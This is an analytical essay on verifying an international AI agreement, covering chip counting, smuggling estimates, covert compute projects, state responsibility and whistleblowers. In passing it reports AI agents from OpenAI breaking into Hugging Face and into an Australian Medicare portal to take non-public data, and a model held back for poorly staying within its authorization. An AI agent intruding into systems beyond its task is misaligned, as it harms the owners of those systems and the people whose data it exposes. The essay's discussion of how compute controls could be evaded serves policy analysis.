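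So OpenAI used Astra internally for at least a month before releasing it, and first used its unreleased successor at least three months ago. These are minimum figures for the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm learns of its rival's progress late, because OpenAI chose when to announce the results. If it had kept quiet, outsiders might not have known that the second model existed.

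Outsiders also have trouble judging how capable such a model is. According to Infobae, OpenAI has not published the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. On average, each published result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial service. Work on that scale is too small for a satellite or a power company to notice.

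The companies say they hold models back for safety, and there is evidence for this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Anthropic also has models that the public cannot use. One of its mathematicians used an experimental version of its Claude model to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns we’re ‘crossing a threshold’*.

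This caution could still cause trouble for an agreement. More than two dozen people with knowledge of internal discussions told the news site Axios in November that the debate now included keeping future frontier models inside the laboratories permanently. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* quotes Anthropic's reply that a model does not become safe because it stays internal. If the companies did keep them inside, foreign governments could not buy those models, which would be the easiest way to see what American AI can do. They would have to guess, and rivals might assume the worst.

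OpenAI recently stopped training its most capable systems for a brief period and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, Bloomberg reported. The public learned of the pause because OpenAI announced it. A foreign government would have found it hard to confirm the pause from outside, since the same data centres kept serving customers. A treaty that stopped training would require far more trust than a voluntary pause of a few weeks, but outsiders would have no better evidence.

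### Who might give a company away

In the model of detection used earlier, each person who knows a secret has a small yearly chance of revealing it. Companies face an extra risk because their staff leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people know about a forbidden project, 15 per cent of them change jobs each year, and each leaver has a 1 per cent chance of telling someone who matters. Departures alone would then have a 26 per cent chance of exposing the project each year. A weapons laboratory can probably keep its people longer. Zelikow and colleagues point out that top AI talent is scarce and comes from many countries, so a company would find it hard to staff a frontier project with people who share a single nationality and loyalty.

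The Axios report is encouraging because two dozen insiders talked about some of the most sensitive matters in the industry. But they were describing lawful work. People who had taken part in a crime would have more reason to keep quiet, unless the law protected those who came forward.

Competitors are another source of leaks. On 15 August, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, made a breakthrough on problems related to the fluid equations. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it heard on 1 September that someone had solved two of the seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. By this account, news of a rival's secret progress took about two weeks to reach OpenAI. The details are in dispute, because the two mathematicians accuse OpenAI of using their work and OpenAI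 denies it. Engineers hiding an illegal project would talk less freely than mathematicians do about proofs.

A company that hears rumours of a competitor's secret project may report them to an inspectorate, because a competitor that cheats would be gaining on it. But a company may also invent a rumour to bring inspectors into a competitor's offices, so inspectors would need to check such rumours before acting on them.

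Companies also choose to publicize work they have not released. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved part of another prize problem, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A year earlier it had revealed that an unreleased model had earned a gold-medal score at the International Math Olympiad, as Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reported. Such announcements help to attract researchers and money. In mid-November 2026 OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was about to list its shares, which would oblige it to publish audited accounts.

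A company that knew its work was illegal would not boast about it. But it also could not sell the model openly, so it would lose most of the reward. It might secretly use the model to improve its permitted products or to trade on financial markets. Either could make a lot of money, but the results might make competitors suspicious. A state that wants the model for its army does not have this problem, which may be the biggest difference between a company that cheats for itself and one that cheats for its government.

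Finally, a secret project, whether at a company or a state site, could be exposed overnight if its agents attacked outside computers. OpenAI first mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model" in July because it was one of the systems that had broken into Hugging Face. In August Gizmodo asked OpenAI how that model was related to the one the company was reportedly showing to federal officials in Washington, and got no reply.

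### Can a startup hide as well as a state?

The table compares a company that cheats on its own, a company that serves as cover for its government, and a state site. The delays in the last row assume a large project. The figures in the second and third columns come from the historical cases. Those in the first are guesses, because there is no good record of companies acting alone.

| | Company acting alone | Company as state cover | State site |
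|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Thousands of chips for a rich startup, a million for a few giants | As large as the business can plausibly explain | As large as the budget allows, but the chips come from companies |
| Cover | Strong, because owning chips is normal | Strongest, because officials help to maintain it | Weak once someone finds the site, because it has no customers |
| Legal protection | Contracts and trade secrets, which its own government can override | Police and courts that look away | Secrecy laws, closed land and closed airspace |
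| Insiders | They change jobs and can go to the police | Few need to know the purpose, and those who talk risk prison | Vetted staff who risk prison, but foreign spies seek them out |
| Outside scrutiny | Investors, landlords, competitors and tax officials | The same people, whom officials can mislead or silence | Mostly foreign intelligence services |
| Likely delay before discovery | Perhaps one to three years | 4 to 16 years | 2 to 9 years |

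A startup can hide a project with eight chips, or even a few hundred, as easily as a state can, and perhaps more easily. Neither would produce a sign worth looking for, and foreign spies are less likely to be watching the startup. The startup could rent the chips it needed for less than the cost of an office.

At 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), the claim is still roughly right for a startup with rich and patient investors. Such a startup can give a better explanation for having the chips than an army could. A government is better at keeping its staff quiet, and it does not have to convince anyone that the money was well spent.

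Almost no startup could hide a project that needs 100,000 H100e. Few could raise the $3 billion, and those that did would need a landlord, a power supplier and a chip maker, any of whom could ask questions. A state can pay for a cluster of this size out of a secret budget. An established AI company could hide the work better than a startup or a state, because it already has the chips and would only have to conceal what it used them for during one month.

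Neither a startup nor a state could expect to keep a new site secret if it held more than 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Only a handful of companies own that much compute, and they are well known. Inspectors would not have to search for these companies' data centres, but they would need access to them.

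## Counting chips to find what is missing

Finding every hidden data centre may be impossible, but only a handful of companies make the chips that go into them. Inspectors could start from the factories, work out how many AI chips exist and check whether they can locate them all. The calculation is

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips located − chips retired.

Suppose factories have made 220 million H100e and owners have retired 20 million, so the world should have a stock of 200 million. If inspectors locate 198 million, 2 million are missing. That is only 1 per cent of the stock, but it is more than Colossus 2 contains, and at full speed those chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 14 hours.

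A gap does not prove cheating. Nuclear inspectors keep the same kind of balance for plutonium, and in 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant had produced 206 kilograms less than expected over 25 years. The shortfall was about 3 per cent of the total, enough for some 25 bombs. Within months officials cut the figure to 59 kilograms, mostly by correcting their estimates of how much plutonium had gone into waste or decayed.

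Errors shared by every site distort the total much more than independent ones. Suppose 1,000 data centres each hold 200,000 H100e, and each count is typically wrong by 1 per cent, or 2,000. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is wrong by only about 63,000 (2,000 × √1,000). But if every site converts its chips into H100e with the same formula, and the formula gives results 1 per cent too high, the total is wrong by 2 million. It would be safer to record each chip by model and serial number and do the conversion later.

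### Where the records break

Cutting-edge AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, according to Scher and Thiergart, so they are easiest to count there. But some chips on every silicon wafer are defective, so inspectors who counted only wafers would have to trust the manufacturer's figure for how many chips worked. Other companies then package the chips with memory. A server maker builds them into machines and sells these to cloud companies, directly or through distributors. The buyer may rent the machines out, move them to another country or sell them second-hand.

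Each chip sale produces an invoice, but nobody collects the invoices in one place. American rules require exporters to trace the final user of a restricted chip, however many companies handle it on the way. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, finds that enforcement is still patchy among resellers and distributors.

In the biggest American case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. According to the indictment, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), that company had no capacity to store or use the quantities it was buying. Counting the servers at its premises might have revealed the diversion.

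In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000, or 37 per cent, unaccounted for. Epoch AI assumes that anywhere between none and all of the missing chips ended up in China, because subtracting one count from the other gives only their number, not their location. Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. In a September report, C4ADS (2026) found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

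The same report shows how few chips appear in public records. The investigators traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They also found 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought within six months as part of much larger contracts. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, the total is roughly 500 chips. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an undercount.

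Retirement is another weak point. An honest company that scraps broken chips without reporting it will appear to be hiding them. An owner could also report working chips as scrap and keep running them, and the count would still balance. To check such reports, inspectors would have to see the remains of the scrapped chips.

### Chips or buildings?

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, partly because a state could split a training run among sites too small to stand out. They doubt that anyone could identify a site with 5,000 H100s from its power supply, since the site needs only about as much power as 5,500 American homes.

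A search for buildings also covers far too many. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use. A rule covering every site above 5 megawatts would include some that run classified government networks, where inspectors would be least welcome. Inspectors who did get in would look for AI chips anyway, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that monitoring the chips from the start may be simpler.

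Besides monitoring the few fabrication plants, inspectors could track the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring such parts of the supply chain could probably prevent secret chip production for years.

Scher and Thiergart's argument is much weaker for chips that already exist, because nobody tracked these millions of chips from the factory. They would combine several imperfect methods to find them. Governments would report what they have, manufacturers would help identify their customers, and intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find the rest. Owners would then move as many chips as possible into a few monitored data centres but still own them. Universities and startups with only a few chips might get tax incentives to move theirs.

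Inspectors could still search for buildings as a second check, and Scher and Thiergart think this might work well if the agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips. The two methods fail for different reasons, so a search could find chips that are missing from the records. Two million missing H100e would need about 1.7 gigawatts even with the newest chips, and somebody may notice where that power is being used.

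Deciding what to count is also a problem. Scher and Thiergart use the definition of an advanced chip in the American export controls, which officials have already had to revise. If engineers learned to train large models on pooled gaming chips, inspectors would have to count those too, and many of them are in people's homes.

### Keeping track of a chip

The simplest tool is a registry in which owners report which chips they have and where, and update the entry when a chip moves or changes hands. Inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are gone. If the inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing chips (1 − 0.99^300). It therefore takes little work to check that the listed chips are where the owner says they are, but this doesn't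 show whether the owner listed every chip.

An owner could also remove chips the day after a visit. To prevent this, inspectors would need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held each chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras, tamper-evident seals and exit controls, and note that nuclear treaties provide precedents for this kind of shared monitoring.

A chip could also report its location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Guangzhou, 2,600 kilometres to the north. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may just be slow.

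This works only while the key stays inside the chip. Anyone who extracted it could have a device near the server answer in the chip's place. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart suspect that existing chips would not withstand a capable state with physical access. They are more hopeful about an added security processor, sealed in an enclosure with the main chip, that would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Each side would still need to be confident that the other had not built in a backdoor.

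According to a November 2024 estimate, a registry would take less than a year to set up, and secure location checks would take at least two years. The added processor would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. New chips with stronger built-in security would take two to five years, including the time to replace enough of the old ones. These timelines all assumed that governments badly wanted the measures in place.

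Progress since then has been modest. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional location software for its chips. This may help a company find stolen hardware, but a state hiding chips would not install it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that even the designers of one of the most detailed plans for an agreement concede that many essential systems do not exist yet. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants two US government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to start research programmes on AI verification, and recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's help.

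The Chip Security Act, proposed in Congress, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export, and would require exporters to report signs of diversion. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, deals with Chinese customers who use American chips through the cloud. Both are meant to enforce American export controls. A treaty would also have to cover chips that never leave the United States and chips that Huawei makes in China, which neither bill would cover.

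### How well the present controls count

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape the current system. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

The analysts estimated this in two ways. They began outside China, with the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing. These total about 282,000 H100e, nearly 90 per cent of it from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. The analysts reduced the figure to allow for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of all diversion is detected, but considered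 anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

The analysts then estimated sales inside China, where reselling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The analysts assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer. Extending the estimate to the end of 2025 gave a median of 700,000 chips. The published figure combines the two results, with more weight on the first.

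Two earlier estimates are of a similar size:

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the figure by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used part of the model behind that figure to estimate the Chinese market. If the model's estimate of a typical dealer's sales is wrong, all three results will be wrong in the same direction.

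If 660,000 H100e is 3 per cent of the world's compute, the world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. The interval therefore runs from about 1.3 to 7.3 per cent of the total, so analysts cannot yet measure the smuggled share to within several percentage points, let alone reduce it to 1 per cent. Smuggling also seems to be growing, from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, although tighter controls gave smugglers more reason to try.

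On-site inspections do not always help either. One Chinese broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips, which was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia's staff. Epoch AI still lists those chips as allegedly smuggled.

An agreement might do much better than this, because China would be declaring its chips rather than welcoming smuggled ones. But these smugglers were mostly traders seeking a profit, and a government hiding chips from inspectors would not need to advertise them to customers.

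### How much a state could hide

The best-known estimate of how much AI compute a state could hide comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. *AI 2040* estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting one year before the agreement, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 per cent interval, and it assumes that the American government carries out the plan's policies competently.

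In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The median estimate was about 1.5 million, or 0.75 per cent of the world total, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project. One branch of the scenario assumes a smaller project of about 500,000 H100e.

The word "unambiguous" matters a lot, because the United States might well know of a gap like Megaspeed's and be unable to tell whether the cause was a covert project, a crooked dealer or bad bookkeeping.

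Judging by the smuggling figures, the estimate also depends on the United States becoming much better at counting chips. If smugglers moved 660,000 H100e and public allegations cover at most 282,000 of them, at least 378,000 reached China without being publicly reported. That was about 1.7 per cent of the world's stock at the time, more than the top of the scenario's interval. American intelligence may know about some of those chips, and the plan includes controls that did not exist in 2025, though nobody has yet shown that such controls would work.

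Friedman raises the related objection that the plan requires declarations and added monitoring equipment for about 99 per cent of the world's compute, and that each side would have to trust the other's opening declaration. In a world with 200 million H100e, the remaining 1 per cent is 2 million, as in the earlier example, which is larger than the authors' median covert project.

The paper nevertheless predicts that such a project would fall far behind, because compute is a key driver of progress in its model. In its scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development, 200 times the 500,000 in the covert project. The project would need almost 17 years to perform as many operations as everyone else's research performs in a month. With 1.5 million H100e, it would need five and a half years.

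That comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage, because a covert project does not compete with the whole world combined. If ten equal developers shared the research compute, each would have 20 times as much as the smaller project, a large advantage that might still be overcome.

How much a covert project gains also depends on what others do with their chips. In the discussion after publication, a defender of the plan conceded that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little while everyone else kept adding compute, but might gain a real advantage under a decades-long halt.

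### What could upset the estimate

Algorithms spread much more easily than chips. A covert project can read other people's papers, and the plan would require companies to publish their research. The plan would therefore let progress come mainly from extra compute, which the covert project cannot copy. Regulators would steer companies towards algorithmic improvements that are hard to transfer, such as methods that work only at large scale or software written for particular hardware. One of the plan's authors has since agreed on a podcast that regulation would have to be the main way to slow algorithmic progress, because openness alone would not discourage it enough.

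If somebody discovered a drastically better algorithm anyway, the ratio of 200 to 1 might no longer matter. One critic observed that if a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, 1.5 million H100e could run more than a million minds of that size. Nobody knows how to write such software, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. Another commenter in the discussion of AI 2040 thinks a surprise from a small laboratory is unlikely, because roughly 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That figure is hard to reconcile with Barnett's count of innovations that took little compute, unless many of them help only in large models.

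Specialists are less worried about secret factories for now. IFP estimates that China's output of AI chips would reach only 1 to 2 per cent of American production in 2026. If an undeclared plant made a tenth of that, it would add the equivalent of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of American production a year. A known factory could hide as many chips by under-reporting its output, which would be much easier than setting up a secret plant. Scher and Thiergart add that very capable AI systems might eventually find new ways to make chips, in which case watching today's supply chain would no longer be enough.

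Chips that a state had set aside before signing would be harder to deal with. In the scenario, the Chinese project has one year to prepare, but a government that saw an agreement coming could start earlier. Rapid growth in chip production would help inspectors, because the 22 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 would make up at most 11 per cent of the stock in early 2029. If the United States and its allies began to track new chips soon, they could follow most of that stock from the factory, even if they could not account for all the older chips. But the chips smuggled by 2025 would amount to 0.33 per cent of the 2029 stock, which is more than the smaller covert project uses.

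Hidden chips would also wear out. One commenter believes most break after about five years of use, and wondered whether the analysis had allowed for this. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and the project could not replace them, 500,000 H100e would shrink to about 295,000 in five years.

The authors say that their team disagreed about covert projects while writing and that they remain substantially uncertain. They also suspect that their forecast favors the cheater too much in one respect, because it assumes that nobody finds the project once it has its chips. They think someone very probably would find it, but they are less sure of that. They expect better lie detectors and monitoring technology to settle the matter by 2040, but nobody can count on either today.

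### Companies with nothing missing

A state that hides chips may not need to train its forbidden model entirely on them. It could develop a method in secret and then use it on a few per cent of its declared clusters, as another commenter on AI 2040 feared. A company could do the same without hiding any chips. Every serial number would match the registry, and no chips would be unaccounted for.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore account for chip-hours as well as chips. A data centre would record what its chips do and show that the hours unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours in practice. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 876 million H100-hours a year. If it can account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 44 million are too few for such a run.

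The same standard does not work for a bigger company. With a million H100e, the unexplained 5 per cent is 438 million H100e-hours, enough for six runs of that size. A lower limit would be hard to verify even at the smaller company, because a run of 10^24 operations takes only 690,000 H100e-hours. To rule one out, the company would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of its chips' time, including the hours when customers were running code that the company could not read.

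## Whether governments can answer for their own companies

A treaty binds the states that sign it, not the companies on their territory, and only the company knows what its chips did in the unexplained hours. A government that promises other governments that nobody on its territory will do forbidden work therefore has to find out what its companies are doing and stop them if necessary.

A government that means to keep an AI agreement can still fail to make its companies comply. Suppose a country has twenty companies able to break the agreement, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one breach is 33 per cent a year. If the government catches three quarters of offenders early enough to stop them, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

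Now suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the government is using a company as cover, and then finds a breach. The rival is equally likely to detect a breach whether or not the government ordered it. If the government supervises its companies badly, the rival should now think there is a 25 per cent chance that the government ordered the breach. If the government supervises them well, that chance is 54 per cent, because companies are less likely to commit a breach independently. Good supervision therefore prevents breaches but makes it harder for a government to plead ignorance of those that still occur.

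In 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a government-funded institute had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The government said it had learned of the experiments only while preparing a fuller declaration for the agency. The IAEA's board called the failure to report a matter of serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. It probably helped that South Korea had reported the work itself and let inspectors in.

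The denial alone was weak evidence, since a guilty government would have denied it too. The government's next actions are better evidence. Suppose an honest government would open the company's premises to inspectors 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 20 per cent. A rival that initially thought guilt and innocence equally likely should then put the chance of guilt at 18 per cent if the government opens the premises, and at 89 per cent if it refuses.

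### When a company's breach counts as the state's

Under the general rules of international law, which the UN's International Law Commission set down in 2001, a state is usually not responsible for what a private company does. It is responsible if the company exercises official powers, acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or does something that the government later adopts as its own.

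Courts have read "control" narrowly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because there was no proof that the United States had controlled the operations in which they occurred. A government that paid for a company's data centre but gave no written instructions could similarly argue that it did not control what the company did there.

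A treaty can close this gap by putting a state in breach if it lets a private company violate the terms. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for private activities in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would similarly require each party to prohibit and prevent certain research, but it leaves the details of enforcement open.

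Governments could then not use ignorance as an excuse, but honest governments would sometimes be punished for their companies' crimes. As with false alarms, that weakens the incentive to obey. A lighter penalty for governments that find and report a breach themselves would reduce the problem, although a guilty government could exploit it by blaming a company once exposure looked likely.

### How chemical and nuclear treaties reach industry

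The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to cover a large private industry because many of the chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses. Each member must ban the activities the treaty forbids, both for everyone on its territory and for its citizens abroad. It must also have a national authority that deals with the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW in The Hague.

Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and can also be turned into mustard gas. A plant that makes or uses more than a tonne of it a year must report this to its own government, which includes the plant in an annual declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW visits roughly 240 industrial sites in a normal year. Exporting and importing countries declare the same shipments separately, so the OPCW can also compare their figures. The figures often differ for innocent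 reasons, such as different ways of rounding, and records of AI chip sales probably would too.

Nuclear safeguards depend even more on national records. Each state must run its own accounting system, in which plant operators record every receipt, shipment and stock of nuclear material. The state compiles the records, and the IAEA checks them against its own measurements.

The Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, also covers some research that uses no nuclear material. A state must declare this research if it funds, authorises or controls it. For private research on sensitive subjects such as enrichment, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to inform the agency. This was a reasonable compromise for a field where governments paid for most of the work. In an AI treaty, the same wording would apply the weaker duty to nearly all the important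 laboratories, because they are private.

An AI agreement could copy the basic arrangement, with companies declaring their chips and large training runs to a national authority that passes the figures on. This would help an honest government a great deal, because it would know what its companies have. It would do much less against a dishonest government, which would control the national authority, so the inspectorate would have to check the authority's figures.

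### What governments can demand today

No government yet has an AI authority with the powers such a treaty would need. The table compares the main rules on advanced models, including two that are voluntary and one that is still a bill.

| Rule | Legal force | Main demands | What it would reveal about unreleased work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | 30 days' government access before a release | Models about to go on sale |
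| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Problems during training, but only to the auditor and the company's board |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | Risk plans, incident reports, independent audits | Possibly a lot, depending on what auditors may see |
| California | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Published risk framework, incident reports within 15 days | Summaries of the risks of internal use |
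| New York | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Mainly serious incidents |
| European Union | Binding since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Notice of very large models, risk assessments, incident reports | That a large model exists, if it is meant for the European market |
| China | Binding since 15 August 2023 | Security assessment and registration before many public launches | Very little on paper |

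The American federal government relies on companies' goodwill. Earlier drafts of the June order set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Even 90 days of access before release would not cover a model that a company never releases, such as the one OpenAI used for its mathematical papers. Outsiders cannot judge how well the arrangement works because the government has kept its framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president in September to publish it.

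Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training as well as after release, so the accord in principle covers unreleased work. But it appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company's auditor reports to a committee of that company's board, so the government might not learn what the auditor finds.

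The US government has required more in the past. From late 2023 until January 2025, an order under the Defense Production Act required companies to report large chip clusters and training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A future president could revive it quickly, but a treaty partner would want a requirement that lasts longer than one administration.

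A law would last longer. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most advanced models to accept independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supports mandatory audits. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September the bill's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December. A related proposal would impose a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models. The office of one of its sponsors told Saxena that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

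California's law covers less than a treaty would need to, but it is one of the few that mention internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from models they use only in-house. They do not have to report the training runs themselves, and state inspectors cannot enter their premises to check. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 1 per cent of the cost of renting chips for a training run of 10^26 operations.

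The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, request the source code and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A developer must notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations. But the EU's AI Act largely exempts research before a model reaches the market, and it does not cover AI for military or national security purposes. A company that kept a model for its own use might therefore have no obligations under the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both the Californian and the European requirements.

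China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public and exempt organisations that only do research. Officials can inspect a provider and ask about its algorithms and training data. They also have powers outside AI law, including under a 2017 statute that obliges companies and citizens to assist state intelligence work. The Chinese government can therefore probably find out what a laboratory is doing when it wants to. That should make it easier for the government to keep a promise about its companies, but if a company breaks that promise, foreigners will be slower to believe that the government did not know.

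All these reports go to domestic authorities or the company's board. A rival government would see only what the companies publish, unless a treaty required the rest to be shared.

### How fast the news travelled in Australia

The breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, gives some idea of how quickly a government learns of an AI incident. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

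| Step | Date (Australian time) | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency in charge | 10 September | About 29 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 9 |
| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalent chips could complete about three training runs of 10^26 operations each.

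The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, which it found by searching old records after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay, because such deadlines usually run from when the company learns of the incident. The EU's code of practice for large models allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI had met that deadline, Australia would still have waited up to 59 days. California's law would probably not have required a report, because it mostly covers incidents that involve injury, death or a greater risk of catastrophe.

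Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He agreed that Australia might never have found the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency then took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability and rated its impact as "low".

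Officials were also reluctant to publicize the breach, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about it without mutual agreement. A government that learns of a company's treaty violation would have a much stronger motive to keep it quiet while deciding what to do.

OpenAI has since become faster. It now monitors models in real time during training, and it told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But this was an accident that OpenAI chose to disclose, and a company that trains a forbidden model on purpose can't be expected to report it.

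A treaty would add another reporting step, from one government to the other. Triolo told VOA that after setting up domestic reporting, Washington and Beijing would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. If that threshold depended on the first official assessment, an incident that an agency initially rated "low" might never be reported abroad.

### What insiders could reveal

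When a company or government doesn't want to report, the inspectorate needs individuals who are willing to. Four of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue depend directly on staff: whistleblowing, interviews, resident auditors and joint attestations.

Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. He cites as a model an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. On the same terms, an employee who exposed an AI company could receive $100 million to $300 million if the company paid a $1 billion fine.

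Even a small increase in people's willingness to talk could make exposure much more likely. In the earlier example of a secret known to 200 people, the yearly chance of exposure was 18 per cent. If rewards and legal protection raised each person's yearly chance of talking from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance of exposure would rise to 87 per cent.

A classified state programme pays no fine that could fund an informant's reward, so the inspectorate or other governments would have to provide the money, and the informant would struggle to spend it at home. Scher therefore suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Scher and Thiergart add that the reporting channels would have to withstand intense state surveillance, and they think a programme for informants could start within a year. Some staff might come forward because they fear superintelligence, as the draft treaty suggests.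 But others may believe they are protecting their country, and a government can favour people with that belief when it hires.

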